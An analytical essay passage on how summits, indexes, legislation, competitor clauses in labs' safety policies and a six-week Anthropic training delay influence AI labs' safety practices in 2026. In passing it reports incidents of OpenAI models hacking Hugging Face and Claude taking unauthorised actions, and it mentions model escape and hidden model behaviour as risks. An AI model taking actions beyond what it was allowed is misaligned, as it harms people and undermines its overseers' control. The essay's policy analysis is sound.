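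The index is itself an attempt to influence companies through their reputations. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to counterbalance commercial incentives by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable. Unlike a summit, an index can grade companies against their will, and it doesn't let a failing company present its inclusion as an honour. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. Pressure from the index may have contributed to Meta's rise, but approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States probably mattered more.

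### Gains by companies that hosts leave out

If recognition entrenches the companies that get it, those left out should lose more ground than differences between products would explain. Chinese developers are the obvious test because summit hosts outside China seldom include them, but they have been gaining American users.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Startups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies were using the models for customer service, programming and stocktaking.

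Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One is an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which draws on the committees' report.

Alibaba won that work although none of the seven cases included it, so Airbnb evidently did not need a government to vouch for its supplier. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. That is harsh, but if price matters that much to buyers, a lab's seat at a summit is unlikely to sway many of them.

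Alibaba has gained users more than income. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, because a company that downloads an open model owes nothing for it. This makes market share hard to measure. Sales figures would put Alibaba's share of Airbnb's customer service at zero, although Alibaba's model does a large part of the work. Usage figures would be more informative, but a company that downloads a model doesn't have to tell anyone, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledges that much of this use is hard to track.

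The outsiders also gained in open-weight models, a part of the market that the American leaders had largely left open. The committee says the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. We therefore can't tell from Qwen's success at Airbnb whether recognition helps OpenAI or Anthropic sell their most expensive models or win government contracts, where officials' opinions count for more. The committees also argue that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to answers harvested from American models. If that is right, these developers can stay close behind the incumbents however much recognition the incumbents get.

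The committees' remedies could help American incumbents more than any summit has. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Security may well justify this, since nobody can fully check a model for hidden behaviour. But it would also protect American labs from their cheapest competitors, and a small company that had built its product on Qwen would have to start again. In their report, the committees also call for an American programme of open-weight models, which could give such companies an alternative. The American labs' advantage would come from their nationality and, at most in small part, from recognition.

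### Anthropic's leaked bill

A lab with access to lawmakers can seek laws that burden its rivals more than itself, or laws that are weak for everyone. Critics often call both "regulatory capture", but the first kind harms smaller companies, while the second exposes the public to more risk.

Anthropic provided a test case in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The main terms appear in Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026):

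- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the block, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.
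- Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would register with Commerce, and labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.
- Federal law would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and the reporting of incidents, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Under the first of these terms, the government could not block a model that was about to help someone injure 40 people and do $900 million of damage. It also could not act on a much larger danger that was real but not yet imminent.

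*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), by Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it makes a dangerous model harder to stop. A careless lab could easily pass its audits if, as Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted, unlicensed evaluators competed to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

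The draft fits the second kind of influence much better than the first. A startup could easily afford the unlicensed checks. Overriding state laws would spare every developer some paperwork, which would especially help small ones because they have the fewest lawyers to deal with 50 sets of rules. The high bar for blocking a model mostly helps labs whose models might be dangerous enough to meet it, but it would help OpenAI and xAI as much as Anthropic. A company trying to frighten lawmakers into crushing its competitors, as President Trump's former adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of doing, would have asked for stricter rules.

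Anthropic also had its own reason to want a court involved, because in June the Commerce Department had made it withdraw two models by sending a letter. The draft would apparently have ruled that out. This is defensible because a judge can ask officials for evidence, but a government that has to prove an imminent catastrophe in court may act too late.

According to Hashim, Anthropic has long argued that a leading lab gets access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to push for adequate safety laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. He added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because they were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its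 Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. In this case, Anthropic had access and used it to offer a weaker bill than the one Congress already had.

Publicity seems to have helped. Within days, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Dario Amodei went much further in an essay on legislation. He wanted government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and even its training, if it posed an unacceptable risk. He wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. These proposals answer Hashim's two main objections, but what Anthropic now asks of Congress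 in private will be a better guide to its position than an essay.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Labs' own safety policies also include provisions about competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 safety framework, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

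The company openly blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in version 3.4, in effect since July.

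The change came five days after India's government announced the New Delhi commitments, which Anthropic had signed. The change is hard to reconcile with the limits companies promised to keep in Seoul, although Anthropic published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. France invited Amodei to lunch less than four months later.

The marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety policy, lets the company relax its requirements because of a rival's release, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to it, and say publicly what it was doing. It would also keep its own protections at a stricter level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

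There is a good argument for clauses like these, since the lone Careful lab did worst in the two-lab example. A promise probably won't last if keeping it ruins the company, and a lab that admits this is at least being honest. The index's reviewers were unpersuaded and called the changes a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The weakness of a conditional promise is that it depends on what each lab believes about the others. Suppose two labs each promise to stay careful as long as the other does, and neither becomes careful again once it has relaxed. With each new round of models, each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its rival has cut corners. The chance that neither makes this mistake is 81% in one round (0.9 × 0.9), but only 35% over five. Both labs could therefore end up careless although neither wanted to be. If good information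 cut each lab's chance of error to 1%, the chance of getting through five rounds without a mistake would rise to 90%.

Outside institutions might affect the pace of the race more by supplying that information than by issuing invitations, but so far they supply very little of it. The US government doesn't have to publish its test results, labs can remove evidence from evaluators' reports, and a summit guest list doesn't show how long anyone spent on testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

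### A six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down voluntarily nine months after giving up its promise to pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was ready to extend the delay if necessary.

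Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The two figures differ so much because Anthropic's staff can continue their research during the six weeks, and the postponed run will benefit from any better training methods they find.

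Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law might set this period at 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects the waiting periods to matter more than the delay in training, because AI now does so much of the work of building its successors.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
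|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. They also depend on the assumption that the wait continues as AI research speeds up and, for the longer wait, that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Anthropic has promised only the shorter wait, as a trial. Lifland and his colleagues support the waiting periods but want a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while the United States negotiates with China.

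An estimate in days leaves out part of the delay's purpose. Anthropic slowed down instead of racing, whether or not dangerous AI arrives much later as a result. If the six weeks prevent the theft of a powerful model's weights, the benefit will be far greater than that of a two- or three-day delay. But outsiders can't easily check whether the pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be egregious and that someone inside would probably expose it. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to say which commenter is right.

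### What slowed the labs

No host had offered Anthropic anything for delaying. The accord it signed at the White House in September contains no duty to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Anthropic also already had its places at summits and lunches, and had kept them after weakening its safety policy. Recognition from governments is therefore a poor explanation for the delay, unless Amodei was hoping to persuade the next Congress. He presents the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the laws he proposes, and a lab that has itself slowed down can more credibly ask lawmakers to slow every lab.

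Amodei's own theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", gives reputation a larger role, but with a different audience. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This incentive is plausible, since labs compete hard for staff, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's good influence, without figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a lab has to stay near the front for this to work well, which pushes its rivals to go faster too, a tension Amodei concedes.

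Accidents seem to have done more than reputation to slow the labs in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some work on models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had found that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The newsletter mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* also links the pause to the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and says OpenAI had never before voluntarily paused training for safety reasons.

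A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some development and testing after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams had also stopped work on new features. Anthropic was reacting to its own incidents, so it doesn't appear to have been copying OpenAI. No invitation or partnership in the seven cases moved as many people onto safety work as quickly.

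Governments slowed some releases directly. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #77* that the US government's interventions in June kept GPT-5.6 from the public until 9 July. The interventions also took Anthropic's two best models off the market. Both episodes held back products that were ready to sell, whereas no summit is known to have delayed a release.

Customers push labs both toward and away from caution. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports, citing Axios, that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. The refusal may have won Anthropic many small customers, though a few days of downloads are weak evidence of lasting sales. Airbnb and the other companies in the House investigation cared more about price. The military rewards labs for accepting more uses of their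 models. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work, and the index's reviewers counted this against the industry.

Employees now put pressure on labs too, and they are harder to ignore than campaign groups because a lab can't easily replace its best researchers. In the summer of 2026, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff signed a letter asking for more coordination on pace.

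Investors' reactions are the hardest to predict. In August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause means the next product will be late, but a serious accident just before the sale could cost investors much more. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late for the announcement to help sell them. As a listed company, it will now have to explain any further delay to shareholders, who can sell their shares the same day a rival launches a product.
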